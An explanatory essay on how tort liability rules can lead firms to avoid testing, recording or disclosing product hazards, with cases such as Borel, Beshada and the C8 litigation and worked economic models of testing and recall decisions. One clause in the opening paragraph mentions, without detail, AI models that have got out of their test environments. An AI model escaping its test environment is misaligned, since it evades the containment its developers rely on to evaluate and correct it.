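# Liability rules that reward not knowing: how fear of admission costs shapes what firms measure and disclose

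## How legal liability can make a firm prefer not to know

Legal liability makes a firm answerable in law for harm, usually by requiring it to pay the people who suffered it. Liability is partly meant to make firms more careful, but some legal scholars argue that it can also discourage them from looking for hazards, if they would pay more for a hazard they had found than for one they never looked for. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) makes this argument about chemicals that cause disease years after exposure. Wagner wrote that a manufacturer that does no research can generally avoid liability, because nobody else is likely to do the research, while a manufacturer that tests may produce evidence that people suing it can use. The same concern arises over beryllium, a light metal whose dust damages the lungs, and over AI developers whose models have got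 out of their test environments.

Suppose a company has sold a floor sealant for twelve years. One of its chemists suspects that the vapor damages the kidneys and proposes an animal study that would take two years and cost $3 million. The company's lawyer points out that a bad result would be evidence for every past customer with kidney disease. Kidney disease has many causes, and at present none of those customers could show that the sealant was to blame. Changing the formula would not reduce the company's liability for cans it has already sold. Liability for harm done before anyone finds or admits the hazard is called legacy liability.

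A company has to decide whether to run a study, what to write down if it does, and whether to tell customers, a regulator or anyone else. Liability can distort each choice, and not always in the same direction. Ben-Shahar (2004), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, finds that products liability law gives a manufacturer a bad incentive when it learns more about a product's dangers after selling it and has to decide on a recall. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, finds that strict liability can even push a seller to test too much, in secret, so that it can drop or fix a harmful product before the public notices. The same seller also has a reason to test too little, since a whistleblower might leak a bad result. A company's public silence is therefore poor evidence that it did not test.

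### The legal ideas behind the argument

The sealant customers would sue under tort law, which provides compensation for wrongful harm. In the United States this is mostly state law, which judges developed case by case. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a claimant must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognizes. Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant took care, and the standard example is the sale of a defective product. A claimant who wins on either ground receives compensation. In exceptional cases a court may add punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct, such as disregarding a known danger.

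What the company knew can therefore change what it pays. Actual knowledge is what a firm or its staff knew, and claimants usually prove it from the firm's own documents. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a firm as knowing because a reasonable firm would have found it out. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case included in NYU Law's course outline *Products Liability* (2014), a federal appeals court held a manufacturer to the foresight of an expert with a duty to test its product. Under that rule, ignorance should not excuse the sealant company from liability for whatever the study would have shown.

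It is hard to prove what a test would have shown if the company never ran it. Claimants have to establish general causation, meaning that a substance can cause the kind of harm they suffered, and then specific causation, meaning that it caused the harm in their own case. Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin (2025), in *Reference Guide on Toxicology*, explain that evidence of general causation often comes from animal experiments, while specific causation depends on how much of the substance a person took in, when and how often. A customer who complains that the company never tested its sealant therefore still needs test evidence that the sealant can cause the harm.

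*The Knowledge Remedy* (Lahav, 2020) illustrates this with C8, a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon and released into drinking water in West Virginia. The evidence that C8 caused birth defects came from seven women who worked with it, two of whose children had defects, and this sample was too small to support any conclusion. DuPont then settled a class action by agreeing to spend $107 million on an independent study of the community and to concede general causation for any disease with a "probable link" to C8. About 69,000 residents gave blood samples and information, the researchers found links for some of the diseases on their list, and roughly 3,500 people sued. The case shows that a firm's liability can depend heavily on whether a study exists, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary laboratory result would cost a firm, because the settlement itself gave the study much of its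 legal force.

Lahav holds that such studies cost too much for claimants to fund. Schachtman Law's *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal* (2020) calls this demonstrably false. Claimants, their lawyers and advocacy groups have paid for studies in litigation over asbestos, silicone breast implants, welding fumes and several drugs, and researchers can also query existing health databases in Denmark or Sweden. This is a fair objection to the claim that outsiders never do the research, but it is weaker for a product that nobody yet suspects. Lawyers invest in disputes that already look promising, and a national health database is much more likely to record a patient's prescriptions than the brand of sealant on their floor.

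Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. It gives a firm reason to decide separately whether to find something out and whether to write it down. Lawyers can question the chemist under oath about a conversation in a corridor, but an email is easier to find and harder to explain away. Legal privilege keeps certain communications, chiefly those with lawyers, out of discovery. The leading case for companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), which arose from a drug company's internal inquiry into payments abroad. The Court described the privilege as a means to encourage "full and frank communication" between lawyers and clients. The privilege covers the communication but not the underlying facts. The sealant company could withhold a letter asking its lawyer about the study, but it could not make the kidney data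 secret by sending the lawyer a copy. A company can also lose the privilege. DuPont waived it, and the West Virginia courts let claimants use emails in which the company's own lawyers lamented that C8 emissions had risen despite internal commitments to cut them.

### Admission cost and the four-step claim

Admission cost is how much more a firm expects to pay for causing a harm if it has found, recorded or disclosed the hazard than if it has not. It includes damages, penalties and legal fees, but not lost sales, since customers may leave whether or not the firm is legally liable.

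Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one in ten chance the sealant is harmful, and that the study would settle the matter. If it is harmful, past customers have suffered injuries worth $200 million, and future customers will suffer another $150 million unless the company changes the formula. In that case, without the study, claimants have a 5% chance of proving their case, so the company can expect to pay $10 million for the past injuries. With a bad result in evidence, the chance rises to 60% and the expected payment to $120 million. The admission cost is the $110 million difference, before any punitive damages.

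At the time of the decision, the chance of a bad result is only one in ten, so the company counts this cost as $11 million, on top of $3 million for the study. The study would let it reformulate in time. Leaving aside the price of the new formula, that would spare future customers $15 million of injury on average, and a public authority would pay $3 million for it. But the company would save only $750,000, because without the study it expected to pay for just 5% of those injuries, so it is better off not running the study.

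Now suppose that university researchers will publish the same finding some years later, once the further injuries have happened. Claimants then have their 60% chance whether or not the company ran the study. The admission cost falls to zero, and a $3 million study saves the company $9 million in expected claims. The argument depends heavily on whether anyone else will find out. Wagner similarly cautions that it may not hold for harms that appear immediately after exposure, or for rare diseases linked to a single substance, because causation is much easier to prove there.

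Stated in full, the claim has four steps:

1. Finding a hazard raises the liability that a firm can expect.
2. The firm foresees this.
3. It therefore looks, records or tells less than it otherwise would.
4. More harm follows as a result.

Statutes, court decisions and jury awards provide evidence about the first step. They are most useful when they allow a comparison between defendants who knew about the harm they caused and defendants who caused similar harm without knowing. Foresight depends on what managers and lawyers thought at the time, so a memo written before the decision is better evidence than a witness's explanation years later.

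It is hardest to establish that foreseeing liability changes what firms do. Wagner took the scarcity of toxicity tests as confirmation that manufacturers were choosing ignorance, but tests can be missing for other reasons. Wagner also noted that apparently nobody had yet studied how liability rules affect testing for delayed harms. Better evidence would be an increase in testing or disclosure after a change in the law that lowered the admission cost and left most other things alone. A document in which somebody gives liability as the reason for not testing would also help, though it would be evidence about only one firm.

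To show that more harm followed from a firm's preference not to know, one has to show that the firm could have obtained the information, that it or a regulator would have acted on it, and that acting would have prevented injuries. Some information is impossible for any firm to obtain. Wagner uses the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term "trans-scientific" for questions that can be stated in scientific terms but cannot be answered scientifically. For example, an experimenter would need three million exposed animals, and three million more for comparison, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. Liability does not explain the absence of that experiment. One also has to subtract the harm prevented by information that lawsuits reveal. In a 2021 article discussed in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, Burch and Lahav argue that tort suits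 very often transfer information as well as money. C8, for example, came to public notice because a farmer sued over his dying cattle.

### Not looking, hiding and casting doubt

Chosen ignorance means declining to obtain available information because of the consequences of having it. It differs from withholding a bad result that the firm already has. As an example of withholding, Eaton and colleagues cite Arena Pharmaceuticals, which told investors that animal studies supported the safety of its weight-loss drug while rats in one of its own studies were developing cancer. An investor sued over those statements, and a federal appeals court sided with the investor in 2016.

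Firms can also try to discredit other people's research. Wagner (2004) argues that when the stakes are high, firms both resist producing incriminating information and invest in discrediting public research. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) calls for courts to make firms investigate what they have avoided learning, as well as disclose what they know. But a firm that criticizes a study may be acting in good faith, since some studies are poor. Schachtman Law cites misconduct in research that claimants' lawyers paid for.

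Real cases often mix these kinds of conduct. On Lahav's account, DuPont knew by the 1980s that C8 might cause cancer, but it hid what it knew and decided not to study the risk further. Lahav says it made that decision because C8 was so useful and lucrative, which is a motive a company could have even in a country with no tort law.

### Other reasons for silence

Cost alone could lead a firm with thin margins to skip a carcinogenicity study, which Wagner puts at $2–4 million in the mid-1990s. But cost would not explain why a firm also skipped cheap screening tests, or why it was more reluctant to test an old product with many past users than a new one with none.

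When a manufacturer pays to show that a common chemical is safe, every other seller can use the finding for free. Each firm may therefore wait for another to do the testing, even if none of them fears a lawsuit. Sharing the cost across the industry should solve this problem, but it would do little for a firm worried that the results could be used as evidence against it.

Fear of losing customers can discourage a firm from disclosing a hazard, since a known hazard makes a product harder to sell. The same fear can also encourage safety. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that market forces would often lead firms to make products safer even without product liability, because their sales may fall otherwise. Wagner doubts that the market rewards testing for delayed harms, because consumers tend to assume that products are safe and seldom connect a disease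 with something they used decades earlier. A firm that fears only for its sales should disclose as little where nobody can sue it as where people can.

Managers may also sincerely disbelieve bad news, or never receive it. Wagner cites a study of nine companies by Eads and Reuter, who found that responsibility for design was so divided that executives could wrongly assume somebody had already tested for safety. Managers may expect to change jobs before any disease appears. Someone who has worked with the sealant for twelve years and never met a customer with kidney problems may honestly think the chemist is wrong. It is not always possible to tell from the files whether that person was sincere or suspected the chemist was right and did not want it confirmed, because in either case they would turn down the study and could give its price as the reason.

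## Which legal rules penalize knowledge and which penalize ignorance

A company that turns down a safety study may never be held liable for that decision, or a court may find that it should have known what the study would have shown. The outcome depends on which legal rule the claimant relies on, and one lawsuit often involves both rules that penalize knowledge and rules that penalize ignorance.

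### Proving what caused the injury

The ordinary rule on causation gives the most protection to a firm that has not studied whether its product causes harm. A claimant must show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. Courts differ on whether to admit animal studies, and some insist on epidemiology, the statistical study of disease in groups of people. According to Wagner, all of them require some scientific research showing that the product can cause that kind of injury. If nobody has done that research, a judge will probably dismiss the case before a jury hears how the manufacturer behaved, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

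Courts do not ask why the research is missing, and Wagner thinks they should. Some questions are trans-scientific, meaning that no amount of money would answer them. For example, scientists cannot say exactly how far a result in rats applies to people, because testing a suspected poison on people would be unethical. Wagner calls other gaps "preventable", meaning that a suitable test exists but nobody has paid for it. In 1984 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, listed 33 laboratory tests that together give a rough idea of whether a chemical causes cancer, birth defects or damage to the nervous system. One or two were enough for a first screening. Claimants bear the burden of both kinds of gap, although the manufacturer could have run the screening tests before selling the chemical.

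A manufacturer also controls much of what an outside researcher would need. The composition of a product may be a trade secret, and the National Research Council had to leave some chemicals out of its study because it could not find out what was in them. Wagner cites companies that persuaded the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that disclosing a specific health effect could reveal a secret ingredient, since researchers had studied so few chemicals that the effect might identify it. The government's testing program took six to eight years per chemical, and a claimant may have to sue sooner. These obstacles matter less when a product's ingredients are published, because any university laboratory can buy the product and test it.

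Lowering the standard of proof would not necessarily help. Some scholars have proposed that courts award damages in proportion to the probability that a product caused the disease, so that a claimant who shows a 30% probability gets 30% of the full sum. Wagner points out that someone must still estimate that probability from research. Firms that had done no testing might then be the only ones sure to pay nothing, which would make testing even less attractive.

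### Failure to warn and the state-of-the-art defense

The manufacturer's knowledge starts to matter if a claimant can prove causation. A common claim over a toxic product is failure to warn. In most states the manufacturer is liable if it sold the product without an adequate warning of a danger that was known or knowable at the time. A firm that finds a hazard therefore has to warn its customers or expect to lose such claims. The New Jersey Supreme Court explained in 2020 that courts in the state also presume a worker would have followed a proper warning, so a firm needs evidence to argue that a warning would have made no difference.

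The state-of-the-art defense protects a manufacturer that could not have known of a product's risk. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), an electrician who had worked around asbestos in a naval shipyard from 1941 to 1976 brought a strict liability claim. The California Supreme Court held that the manufacturers could present evidence that the risk was "neither known nor knowable by the application of scientific knowledge available" when they made or distributed their products. It reasoned that a warning has to convey information, so a manufacturer cannot warn of an unknowable risk.

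This is still stricter than negligence. If a manufacturer's own tests found no danger but other scientists' tests did, a jury in a negligence case might decide that the manufacturer reasonably gave no warning. The California Supreme Court would hold the manufacturer liable anyway. Justice Mosk, who dissented in part, thought the difference was often slight in practice, because under either theory the claimant wins only if the defendant knew or should have known of the risk.

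The effect on testing depends on what "knowable" means. If jurors take it to mean what scientists had already published, a firm does better when nobody publishes anything. If it covers whatever an available test would have shown, skipping the test gives a firm no defense. Wagner cites two California appeals court decisions that took the second, more demanding view. One counted long-term animal studies of a medical device as part of the state of the art, and the other counted follow-up studies after complaints about tampons. On that reading, the sealant company in the earlier example could not use the defense, because it could have run the kidney study but chose not to.

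States differ over the state-of-the-art defense. When Wagner wrote, Iowa treated it as a complete defense, and Colorado and Kentucky presumed that a product meeting the state of the art was not defective unless the claimant showed otherwise. Courts in Oregon and Pennsylvania had rejected the defense.

This unevenness contributes to what Wagner calls the "penalty for knowledge". Claimants usually choose where to sue, so a manufacturer cannot count on having the defense. Even in a state that allows it, jurors may decide that a testing program fell slightly short of the state of the art. The manufacturer then loses the defense, and claimants can use any bad test results against the company.

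A firm can also benefit from what it learns. In the sealant example, the study had a nine in ten chance of finding no harm, and the company could then use that result to defend itself. Something similar happened in the litigation over Bendectin, a morning sickness drug. Epidemiologists had studied it extensively and mostly found no link with birth defects, so some courts refused to let claimants rely on animal studies. Wagner's argument is strongest for a firm that already suspects a problem.

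### The duty to test, and liability for undiscoverable dangers

Clarence Borel installed insulation from 1936 until 1969, when asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, disabled him. He also developed mesothelioma, a cancer, and died before his case came to trial. The insulation manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger until about 1968. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument and upheld the jury's verdict for Borel.

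The decision (text on Justia) limits the duty to warn to dangers that are reasonably foreseeable. But it holds manufacturers to an expert's foresight, so they must keep up with the science and test their products, and their research must be "commensurate with the dangers involved". The evidence suggested that none of the manufacturers had ever tested its product's effects on insulation workers, but the court held that the jury could still find the danger foreseeable.

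The duty to test raised the standard for what the manufacturers should have foreseen, but failing to test did not by itself make them liable. Borel still had to prove that their products had injured him, and he could do so because other people had done the research. The Fifth Circuit noted that British investigators had examined asbestos textile workers in 1928 and 1929, and that the US Public Health Service had documented the risk in textile factories in 1938. Nobody disputed that asbestos dust had caused Borel's asbestosis. The floor sealant's customers have no such research to rely on.

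The New Jersey Supreme Court went further in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), when workers and their families asked it to strike the state-of-the-art defense from six asbestos cases. For its decision, the court assumed that the medical profession had been unaware of the danger. It held that manufacturers could not use the defense in a strict liability case over a failure to warn, even if nobody could have discovered the danger at the time of sale. The court reasoned that strict liability concerns the safety of the product, so the manufacturer's fault is irrelevant.

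The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected the defendants' argument that liability for undiscoverable dangers could not prevent accidents. It reasoned that what scientists can discover depends partly on how much industry has spent on safety research, so making manufacturers pay for hazards they missed would encourage them to spend more. It also doubted that jurors could work out what scientists would have known in a given year if companies had funded enough research earlier.

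The court offered no evidence for this prediction about how firms would behave. In a 1988 case about prescription drugs, the California Supreme Court instead warned that manufacturers liable for unknowable risks might not develop new products, for fear that later advances in science would increase their liability. Both courts could be right, since a firm might test its existing products more and introduce fewer new ones.

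The New Jersey Supreme Court soon narrowed the rule. In *Feldman v. Lederle* (1984), which concerned an antibiotic that can discolor teeth, it allowed the manufacturer to use the state-of-the-art defense. But it again refused the defense in a 1986 asbestos case. In *Becker v. Baron Bros.* (1994), it overturned a ruling that every asbestos product sold without a warning is defective as a matter of law.

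Even the broadest version of the rule would do little for the sealant company's customers. They would no longer have to show that anyone could have known of the danger, but they would still have to prove that the sealant causes kidney disease. The $110 million admission cost in that example came from how much a bad result would improve the claimants' chances. If it would improve them only by helping to prove causation, abolishing the state-of-the-art defense would not reduce that cost.

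These rules have much more effect when the cause of an injury is obvious. Suppose the sealant burned people's skin within minutes. Claimants could prove causation without the company's help, and the company would struggle to explain why it had skipped a simple skin test. The company would save money by testing before the first sale. The rules also have more effect when doctors can trace a disease to one substance, as they can with asbestosis. Wagner cites an estimate that people filed between 33,000 and 50,000 asbestos cases in the years after Borel's.

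### Punitive damages and willful blindness

A court that ignores a firm's knowledge when awarding compensation will still consider it when a claimant asks for punitive damages. Schachtman Law's *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand*, which is critical of the New Jersey rule, describes an asbestos case in which the claimant sought punitive damages and planned to present detailed evidence about the state of the art. The manufacturer objected because it was barred from raising its own state-of-the-art defense. The claimant gave up the benefit of the 1982 decision, went to trial on negligence and punitive damages, and lost.

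To win punitive damages, a claimant normally has to show that the defendant consciously disregarded a danger, or something close to that. Showing that the defendant should have known is not enough. A memo recording a bad test result can therefore cost a firm far more than not testing, especially if the firm then carries on as before. But a firm that learns of a danger today did not consciously disregard it when it sold the product last year. If it promptly warns customers and fixes the product, there may be little to punish. Punitive damages are thus likely to discourage testing mainly by firms that expect to do nothing about a bad result.

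A court can also treat a firm as knowing something it deliberately avoided learning. The leading definition of this willful blindness comes from a patent dispute, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a French company's deep fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning that it had copied the fryer. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a company is liable for inducing others to infringe a patent only if it knows that their actions infringe, and that willful blindness counts as knowledge. Willful blindness requires that the company believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Deliberate indifference to a known risk is not enough.

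Both conditions make the doctrine hard to apply to an untested product. A manager who sees a one in ten chance that the sealant damages kidneys does not believe that harm is highly probable. A company that never commissions a study has arguably taken no deliberate action, and the Court criticized the lower court for a test that did not require "active efforts" to avoid knowing. The claim would be stronger if the manager had seen alarming early results and told the chemist to stop testing. The decision also interprets a patent statute, so a state court hearing a products liability claim does not have to follow it. Even a plaintiff who proved willful blindness would still have to prove that the sealant caused harm.

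### Reporting duties

Federal law makes manufacturers of new drugs and pesticides investigate safety by requiring them to submit data before they can sell their products. Many other duties cover only information that a firm already has. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a manufacturer must tell the EPA if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk. It must also notify the agency before making a new chemical and submit any safety tests it has, but traditionally it could say that it had none.

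Wagner argues that such duties can reward a firm for not testing. A manufacturer that reports a bad result can expect the EPA to demand more tests or begin lengthy proceedings over whether to restrict the product, while one with nothing to report is likely to escape attention. When Wagner wrote, the agency generally had to find that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that people might be heavily exposed to it, before it could require a test, and it often lacked the data to make either finding. The duties' vague wording also leaves it unclear when a suspicion becomes reportable, which gives a firm a reason not to write down a definite conclusion.

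The penalty for reporting may have been modest, though, since the EPA restricted only about 10% of the new chemicals that manufacturers reported to it. Wagner's account is also partly out of date, because in 2016 Congress made it easier for the EPA to order tests and required it to decide on the risks of each new chemical before anyone can manufacture it. But a firm that must report what it knows about an existing product still has some reason not to learn more, unless the agency has singled that product out.

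### Repairs and internal investigations

Evidence law protects fixing a hazard better than it protects investigating one. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a claimant cannot prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning by pointing to a measure taken after the injury that would have made it less likely. The rule aims to avoid discouraging safety improvements. If the sealant company changed its formula, a customer injured before the change could not use the new formula to prove that the old one was defective. The court could still admit the change for another purpose, such as showing that a safer formula was feasible if the company denied it.

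State rules vary. California's highest court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's equivalent rule does not apply to strict liability claims. The court thought it was unrealistic to expect a mass producer to leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep an improvement out of evidence.

Rule 407 does not usually cover the investigation that led to the repair. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), a federal appeals court distinguished tests made after an accident from the steps a company takes to correct problems found in those tests. A court might therefore exclude evidence of the sealant company's new formula but let the jury hear about the kidney study that prompted it.

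A company can try to protect an investigation from disclosure by putting lawyers in charge. Courts protect privileged communications. They also protect documents that a company prepares because it expects litigation, although a claimant who badly needs them and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere may obtain some. A routine safety review does not qualify. A firm therefore has more protection if it waits for the threat of a lawsuit before investigating, and it has a reason to limit what its engineers write down in the meantime.

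Companies have asked courts for a separate privilege that would let them withhold candid self-criticism in lawsuits. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to apply one to routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have many other motives for these reviews and would rarely abandon them for fear of disclosure. If that is right, this kind of admission cost has little effect on how much firms investigate their own safety. But the judges were relying on their own sense of how companies behave, as the New Jersey judges were when they predicted more safety research.

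### Making firms find out

Under Lahav's "knowledge remedy", a defendant that failed to study its product would have to fund the missing research. Wagner later built on this idea, proposing that courts make firms investigate what they have avoided learning, because controlling what scientists know can cost a company less than giving up a profitable but harmful activity.

If a court could order the missing study, a company that refused to run one might only postpone the result. But it is hard to decide how much evidence claimants should need before a judge makes the order. Requiring scientific proof that the product is harmful would recreate the original problem, while requiring almost no evidence would make companies pay for studies of harmless products whenever somebody fell ill. Other grounds for suspicion, such as a cluster of complaints or a chemist's rejected proposal, would be a more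 sensible threshold, but claimants would have to learn of them first.

The table shows how each rule is likely to affect whether a firm looks for a hazard, records what it finds and tells others. It assumes that the harm is delayed and has several possible causes, and that nobody else is likely to study it.

| Rule | What triggers it | Looking | Recording | Telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of general causation | Any claim for injury | Discourages, since a bad result may supply the missing proof | Discourages | Discourages |
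| Failure to warn, with a state-of-the-art defense | No adequate warning of a known or knowable danger | Depends on whether "knowable" includes what tests would have shown | Mixed, since records can prove both care and knowledge | Encourages warnings to future customers |
| Duty to test and expert standard | No warning of a danger that an expert who tested would foresee | Encourages, but weakly unless claimants can prove causation | Encourages records of careful testing | Encourages warnings |
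| Strict liability without a state-of-the-art defense | No warning, even of an undiscoverable danger | Encourages, but weakly unless claimants can prove causation | Little effect | Encourages warnings |
| Punitive damages | Conscious disregard of a danger | Discourages a firm that would not act on the result | Discourages | Encourages prompt warnings once a firm knows |
| Willful blindness | Belief that a fact is highly probable, and deliberate steps to avoid learning it | Encourages only a firm with strong suspicions | Discourages recording suspicions | Little effect |
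| Duty to report existing information | Possession of the information | Discourages | Discourages definite conclusions | Requires it |
| Mandatory testing before sale | Application to sell the product | Requires it | Requires it | Requires it, at least to the regulator |
| Rule 407 | A safety measure taken after an injury | Little effect | Little effect | Makes it safer to add a warning |
| Privilege and protection for litigation documents | Legal advice or expected litigation | Encourages investigation through lawyers | Moves records into lawyers' files | Discourages, since disclosure can forfeit protection |
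| Court-ordered research (proposed) | Failure to study a possible harm | Encourages, since refusing may only delay the result | Requires a record of the results | Requires disclosure |

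## Economic models of a firm's decision to test

Economists work out the net effect of these rules by assuming that a firm compares what it expects to pay with and without a test, then chooses the cheaper option. Much of this work builds on *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992), which concluded that strict liability leads firms to acquire as much information about risk as is best for society. Under negligence, the outcome depends on exactly how courts judge the firm.

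### When strict liability gives the right incentive

In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) models how a firm decides how much care to take. If the firm spends x on care, an accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability the firm pays for both, so it minimizes the same sum and chooses that level. The same reasoning applies to a safety test, because a firm that pays for all the harm also keeps all the savings from preventing it.

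In an example with invented numbers, a product already on sale has a 20% chance of being hazardous. If it is hazardous, it has already done $60 million of harm and will do $100 million more unless the firm fixes it for $20 million. A test costs $1 million and is always accurate.

If the firm does not test and leaves the product alone, the expected harm is 0.2 × 160 = 32. Fixing the product without testing it also gives an expected total of 32, made up of the cost of the fix and the remaining harm (20 + 0.2 × 60). If the firm tests and fixes the product only after a bad result, the expected total is 1 + 0.2 × (20 + 60) = 17, so the test saves society 15.

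If strict liability applies and every victim can prove their case, the firm expects to pay the same 32 without the test or 17 with it, so it runs the test. The 60 of past harm adds 12 to its expected bill either way and does not affect the choice. Ben-Shahar points out that such a firm bears more than the social cost of its present decision, because it also owes money for past sales. This does not distort the decision as long as the firm owes the same amount for those sales whatever it does next.

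The result also holds only if the firm can afford to pay. If the firm's assets are worth 80, a hazardous product will bankrupt it even if it tests, because the fix and the past claims come to 80. It would spend 1 on the test and save nothing. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it can discourage testing even when proof is perfect.

### Negligence can produce too little testing or too much

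In *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) explain that Shavell considered several versions of the negligence rule. In some, liability depends only on how much care the firm took, while in others it also depends on whether the firm informed itself.

In the example, this difference determines whether the firm tests. Before any test, the fix costs 20 and would prevent an expected 0.2 × 100 = 20 of harm, so a court that considers only what the firm knew could find it reasonable to leave the product alone. The firm would then owe nothing. Testing would cost it an expected 5 (1 for the test, plus a one in five chance of paying 20 for the fix), so it would not test. But if the court treats the failure to test as negligent, the firm expects to pay at least 20 for future injuries, and testing is much cheaper.

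As Shavell explains, a court only has to observe the harm under strict liability, but under negligence it must also determine the right level of care and observe what the firm did. It cannot hold the firm to a standard for conduct it cannot observe. For example, a court could easily miss a study that somebody suggested in conversation and a manager quietly dropped.

Negligence rules can also give firms too strong an incentive to acquire information. Louis Kaplow and Shavell showed this in 1992 for people seeking legal advice about the risks they create. Suppose a firm spends 20 on a precaution because it does not know whether its activity is dangerous. If it learns that the danger is small, a court will no longer expect the precaution, and the firm can save 20 by dropping it. Doing so might cause 15 of extra harm, but victims would bear that harm because the firm has met the legal standard.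 The firm gains 20 from information worth only 5 to society, so it may pay too much for it.

### What changes when victims need the firm's own research

Wagner objects that Shavell's result for strict liability depends on the mistaken assumption that victims have other ways to get the evidence they need to win. The objection does not affect the algebra. In Shavell's model, a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it has tested, but under the ordinary causation rule, a firm that has not tested may never pay. Wagner also notes that Shavell recognizes in the same article that learning about a product's toxicity can leave a firm worse off.

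Suppose that victims in the example win with probability 0.9 if a test result exists and 0.1 if it does not. Not testing then costs the firm 0.2 × 0.1 × 160 = 3.2, while testing costs it 1 + 0.2 × (20 + 0.9 × 60) = 15.8. The test would still save society 15, but it would cost the firm an extra 12.6.

| | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Total social cost | 32 | 17 |
| Firm's cost if victims always win | 32 | 17 |
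| Firm's cost if victims win with probability 0.1 in both cases | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Firm's cost if the probability is 0.1 without a test result and 0.9 with one | 3.2 | 15.8 |

The third row of figures separates two reasons for not testing. Even if victims have a 0.1 chance of winning whatever the firm does, the firm still does not test, because it would pay for a fix that mostly benefits other people. This reason accounts for 3 of the 12.6. The other 9.6 is the admission cost on past harm, which is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.1) × 60.

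The firm would test if victims could prove untested harm with a probability above about 0.49 (15.8 divided by 32). Without the admission cost, the threshold would be 0.25. The admission cost therefore stops the firm from testing only when the probability is between 0.25 and 0.49.

The same calculation works for any set of numbers. Let q be the probability of a hazard, L the past harm, H the future harm, F the price of the fix and k the price of the test. Let a be the victims' chance of winning with a test result and b their chance without one. The firm tests if

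q(bH − F) − k > q(a − b)L.

The left side is what the firm saves on future claims minus what it pays for the test and the fix, and the right side is the admission cost.

Raising damages discourages testing while the gap between a and b is this wide. If courts tripled every award in the example, the firm would expect to pay 9.6 without the test and 37.4 with it. But if the chance of winning were 0.1 with or without the test, tripling the awards would make the firm test, because it would expect to pay 9.6 without the test and 8.6 with it. If awards rose more than tenfold in the original example, the firm would prefer to pay for the fix without testing, assuming that the fix gave victims no evidence.

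In the example, the firm gains no benefit from a clean result, such as a stronger defense or extra sales. Since the chance of a clean result is 0.8, such a result would have to be worth more than 15.75 to the firm to make up the difference.

### Legacy liability and fines for not testing

Suppose victims could prove untested harm with probability 0.4. For a new product that has done no past harm, the firm expects to pay 8 without the test and 5 with it, so it tests. For the product with 60 of past harm, it expects to pay 12.8 without the test and 15.8 with it, so it does not test. The firm's choice switches when past harm reaches 30. The test saves society 15 regardless of past harm, because it cannot undo injuries that have already happened.

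If past harm were 200, the firm would test only if the probability of proving untested harm were above 0.68. It is therefore least willing to test products that have long been on sale and may have injured many people. Wagner cites the legal scholar James Henderson, who warned in 1981 that strict liability might discourage manufacturers from testing products they had already distributed, since most knowledge of hazards comes from private companies.

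A fine for not testing could change the firm's decision. In the original example, the fine would have to exceed 12.6 if the firm were certain to pay it. If a regulator caught only a quarter of the firms that skipped the test, the fine would have to exceed 50.4. If a court could impose the penalty only after a victim had won, the firm would face it with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the penalty would have to exceed 630, almost four times the total harm the product could cause.

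Even a large fine for not testing might achieve little if the firm could keep the result secret. Victims would still have only a 0.1 chance of winning after a bad result, so leaving the product alone would cost the firm 0.1 × 160 = 16, while fixing it would cost 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 26. The firm would run the test to avoid the fine and then not fix the product. If it had to publish the result, victims' chance of winning would rise to 0.9, and fixing the product would cost the firm less than leaving it alone.

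### Recalls as confessions

In Ben-Shahar's model, the firm can keep its research results private, but a recall exposes it to claims. The public treats a recall as an admission that the product is harmful. People who would not otherwise have sued then file claims, including some whose injuries had another cause.

In another invented example, suppose that next year's customers will suffer injuries valued at 100 and that the product will cause 60% of them. Next year's sales would then do 60 in harm but are worth only 50, so the firm should recall the product. Past customers have suffered injuries valued at 50, and the product caused 60% of those too.

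If the firm keeps selling, it earns 50 and pays 90 for the 60% of all injuries that it caused, so it loses 40. If it recalls the product, it earns nothing and pays 50 for all the past injuries, including 20 for injuries it did not cause. It therefore leaves a harmful product on the market to save 10. If past sales had been three times as large, it would keep selling however little next year's sales were worth.

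In Ben-Shahar's notation, the product is harmful with probability q, users of a harmful product suffer injuries H, and the product causes a share π of those injuries. V is the value of future sales, and α is the ratio of past sales to future ones. Society should want a recall if V < πqH. The firm recalls only if V < [π(1 + α) − α]qH. The term in brackets is smaller than π whenever the firm has past customers and some of the injuries have other causes.

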